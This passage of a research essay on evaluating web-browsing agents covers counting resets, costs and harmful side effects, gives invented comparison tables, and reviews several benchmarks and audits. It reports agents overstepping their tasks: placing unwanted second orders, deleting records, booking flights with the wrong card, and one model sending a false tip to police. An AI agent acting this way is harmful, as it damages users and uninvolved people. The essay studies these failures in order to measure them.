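For each task, researchers should report the number of resets, executed actions and model calls, and the time and money spent. Executed actions include replayed actions and those on discarded branches.

These averages should include failed tasks. *Agent Alpha* reports steps and time only for solved tasks, and its running times exclude the time needed to start the system. These omissions can hide much of the work. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that three of six web agents took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends counting retries and backtracking steps, and reporting the time within which 95% of tasks finish. Reporting that time is useful because an average can conceal a few very slow searches.

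Each method should attempt every task several times. Let dᵢ be the difference between two methods' average success on task i. With n tasks, an approximate 95% interval for the overall difference is

d̄ ± 1.96 · s / √n

where d̄ is the mean of these differences and s is their standard deviation. Here n counts tasks, not runs, because five runs of one task tell us little about other tasks. Suppose two methods run once per task and get different results on 20% of tasks. Detecting a true difference of five points with 80% probability would take about 620 tasks, whereas a ten-point difference would take about 150. Many of the experiments on subsets of WebArena and VisualWebArena are too small to detect a five-point effect.

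The harness should also record harmful changes, meaning changes that the task did not call for and the user would object to, such as a second order or a deleted record. Researchers should define these for each task before the runs. The harness can compare the site's database with the starting copy just before every restore and at the end. It should log outgoing messages as well.

Success rates miss such differences even without resets. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details. Using a language model to help search their logs, they found agents that had booked flights with the wrong card.

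### A specimen table

The agents and all figures in the next two tables are invented. Four agents use the same model and harness on 800 shopping tasks, with five runs per task. "Bold search" tries any promising action, while "careful search" postpones risky ones. The "predictor" uses a world model, and the "basic agent" takes one proposed action at a time. Both searches also run with resets disabled. Each percentage has a 95% interval of about ±3 points.

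| Invented agent | Access | Success rate | Success without any harmful change | Harmful changes left at the end, per 100 runs | Harmful changes erased by restores, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold search | Snapshot | 68% | 41% | 3 | 62 |
| Careful search | Snapshot | 62% | 59% | 2 | 6 |
| Predictor | Forward-only | 57% | 49% | 14 | 0 |
| Careful search | Forward-only | 56% | 55% | 5 | 0 |
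| Basic agent | Forward-only | 50% | 45% | 10 | 0 |
| Bold search | Forward-only | 44% | 38% | 38 | 0 |

The fourth column counts a run as a success only if no branch, discarded or not, contained a harmful change.

A conventional table would rank the agents by their best scores, with bold search first, followed by careful search, the predictor and the basic agent. With forward-only access, bold search falls from first place to last. Its Δ is 24 points, compared with six for careful search.

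The predictor and careful search are too close to rank by forward-only success. When harmful changes count against a method, careful search leads by six points, because the predictor sometimes completes the task but also places an unwanted order.

The ranking of the two searches with snapshots also reverses. Bold search has the higher success rate, but it made 62 harmful changes per 100 runs that it then erased by restoring snapshots. If those changes are counted, careful search is 18 points ahead.

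| Invented agent | Access | Restores per task | Executed actions | Model calls | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold search | Snapshot | 19 | 44 | 88 | 12 | $0.88 |
| Careful search | Snapshot | 8 | 31 | 74 | 9 | $0.74 |
| Predictor | Forward-only | 0 | 9 | 40 | 4 | $0.40 |
| Careful search | Forward-only | 0 | 19 | 60 | 6 | $0.60 |
| Basic agent | Forward-only | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 | $0.08 |
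| Bold search | Forward-only | 0 | 23 | 52 | 6 | $0.52 |

Dividing cost by success rate gives $0.16 per completed task for the basic agent and $1.29 for bold search with snapshots. Someone with many cheap, harmless tasks might prefer the basic agent despite its lower success rate.

### Controlling for cost

The case for reporting costs is well established. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. One of these, called warming, prompts GPT-4 for a program and tests it on the examples supplied with the problem. If the program fails, the method prompts GPT-4 again, up to five times in all, and gradually increases the randomness of the answers.

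| Method with GPT-4 | Average accuracy | Range over five runs | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LATS (tree search) | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as the warming baseline and was less accurate on average. Without the simple baselines, readers might have credited LATS's search for results that a single answer could match. Kapoor and colleagues also found that many published scores were higher than the best of their five reruns, which is a good reason to report repeated runs.

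However, these figures include model fees but not resets. In the lamp shop, warming could place four wrong orders before the right one and still look excellent in a table of accuracy and cost.

The team's review of WebArena evaluations found that the forum's limit on how often a user can post affected 30 of the 129 forum tasks in SteP's evaluation. A search that publishes trial posts would reach this limit sooner. Whether a reset lifts the limit depends on where the forum stores its count of posts and whether the reset restores that count.

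Prices change quickly, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, which lets anyone recalculate the cost at current prices. In the 2025 leaderboard, two combinations of model and agent program scored within two percentage points of each other on Online-Mind2Web, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard's time measurements are less reliable, because running many tasks in parallel can cause delays that a single user would not experience.

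### Testing on live sites

Evaluators cannot fully reset live sites. For Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues assembled 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Each task starts at a given address, and the prompt includes an instruction not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and four other agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%.

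These scores compare whole products. Three open-source agents ran on GPT-4o with a limit of 25 steps, Claude 3.7 had 50 steps, and Operator ran in OpenAI's own browser with no stated limit. Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots, so its lead may come partly from having more time to explore.

Online-Mind2Web's published examples are mostly lookups, such as finding a used car or a baggage allowance. The benchmark does not measure how often an agent returned to an earlier page or what it changed on the sites. It is therefore a good test of navigation without resets but a weak test of irreversible actions.

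Live testing alone doesn't make results comparable. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager's 643 tasks and how other teams had used them. The developers of Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were just difficult. They also rechecked only the runs that their automatic grader had marked as failed or unknown, so corrections could only raise the score. Another company, Skyvern, made some tasks easier, for example by accepting a recipe with 4.5 stars instead of 5.

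The audit's overview of past scores lists Google's Project Mariner twice, at 83.5% without tree search and 90.5% with it. The overview includes how each team graded its runs and handled CAPTCHAs, but not what access the agents had. Google could not have restored all of these sites during a task, so the search must have explored them in some other way. Readers need to know how it did this before they compare the search's seven-point gain with a gain measured on WebArena.

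Akkil and colleagues then wrote a stricter version with 535 tasks. It specifies the website to use, sets dates relative to the day of the test, and gives the human graders explicit criteria. The graders agreed on 95.9% of verdicts. Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

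The new rules let testers retry a task after a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or an outage, but not after the agent's own mistake. This restriction prevents teams from quietly giving an agent restart access. The rules don't cover an outage just after the agent has placed an order, when a retry could place a second one.

Akkil and colleagues ask for completion times and for videos or screenshots of every step, but not for a count of resets or harmful changes. A reviewer could find some of those resets and changes in the videos. The clearer task wording also removes some of the risk that such a count would measure. For example, "book a highly-rated hotel" became "find a highly-rated hotel", which requires no reservation.

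### Adding failures to a benchmark

Researchers can also make a sandbox behave more like the live web. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) places a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the website. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error message or hold back the scripts that make its buttons work, without changes to the agent's or the benchmark's code.

They tested one GPT-4o agent on each of three benchmarks, including REAL, which consists of copies of popular websites. They then repeated the tests, telling the agent to refresh the page after an error.

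| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

The instruction almost fully restored the WebVoyager agent's success rate but helped much less elsewhere. On WebArena, a network error also cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because the agent often gave up. The agent would have seemed more efficient if judged by cost per task alone.

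Kara and colleagues log time, model calls and tokens, but they do not test resets or count unwanted changes. Their proxy changes the page the agent receives but does not affect the server. If the fault hides the confirmation page after the agent clicks "Place order", the order can still go through even though the agent sees an error. Refreshing or retrying might then place a second order. A useful extension would inject the fault at that point and count the orders in the shop's database.

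### What a fair comparison costs

The hypothetical comparison would need 24,000 runs and cost about $13,000 in model fees. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because they expected that evaluation to cost about $20,000. A smaller team could run the reset-disabled test on a random subset and report the wider interval that results.

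Live tests are also hard to repeat. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier dataset, 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They plan to replace expired tasks with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years may be based on different tasks. Even on the same day, a site may show different pages in different countries.

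Live tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part, as when Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by using live sites only for lookups and testing purchases, messages and deletions on copies with resets disabled, though this makes the tests somewhat less realistic.

Banning resets would undervalue methods meant for tasks that can be reset. For someone who wants a spreadsheet edited in a private container, the invented bold search is the best of the four methods, with a success rate of 68%. A benchmark could therefore match the access it allows on each task to what the user could reset, with snapshots for the spreadsheet and a single run for the lamp order.
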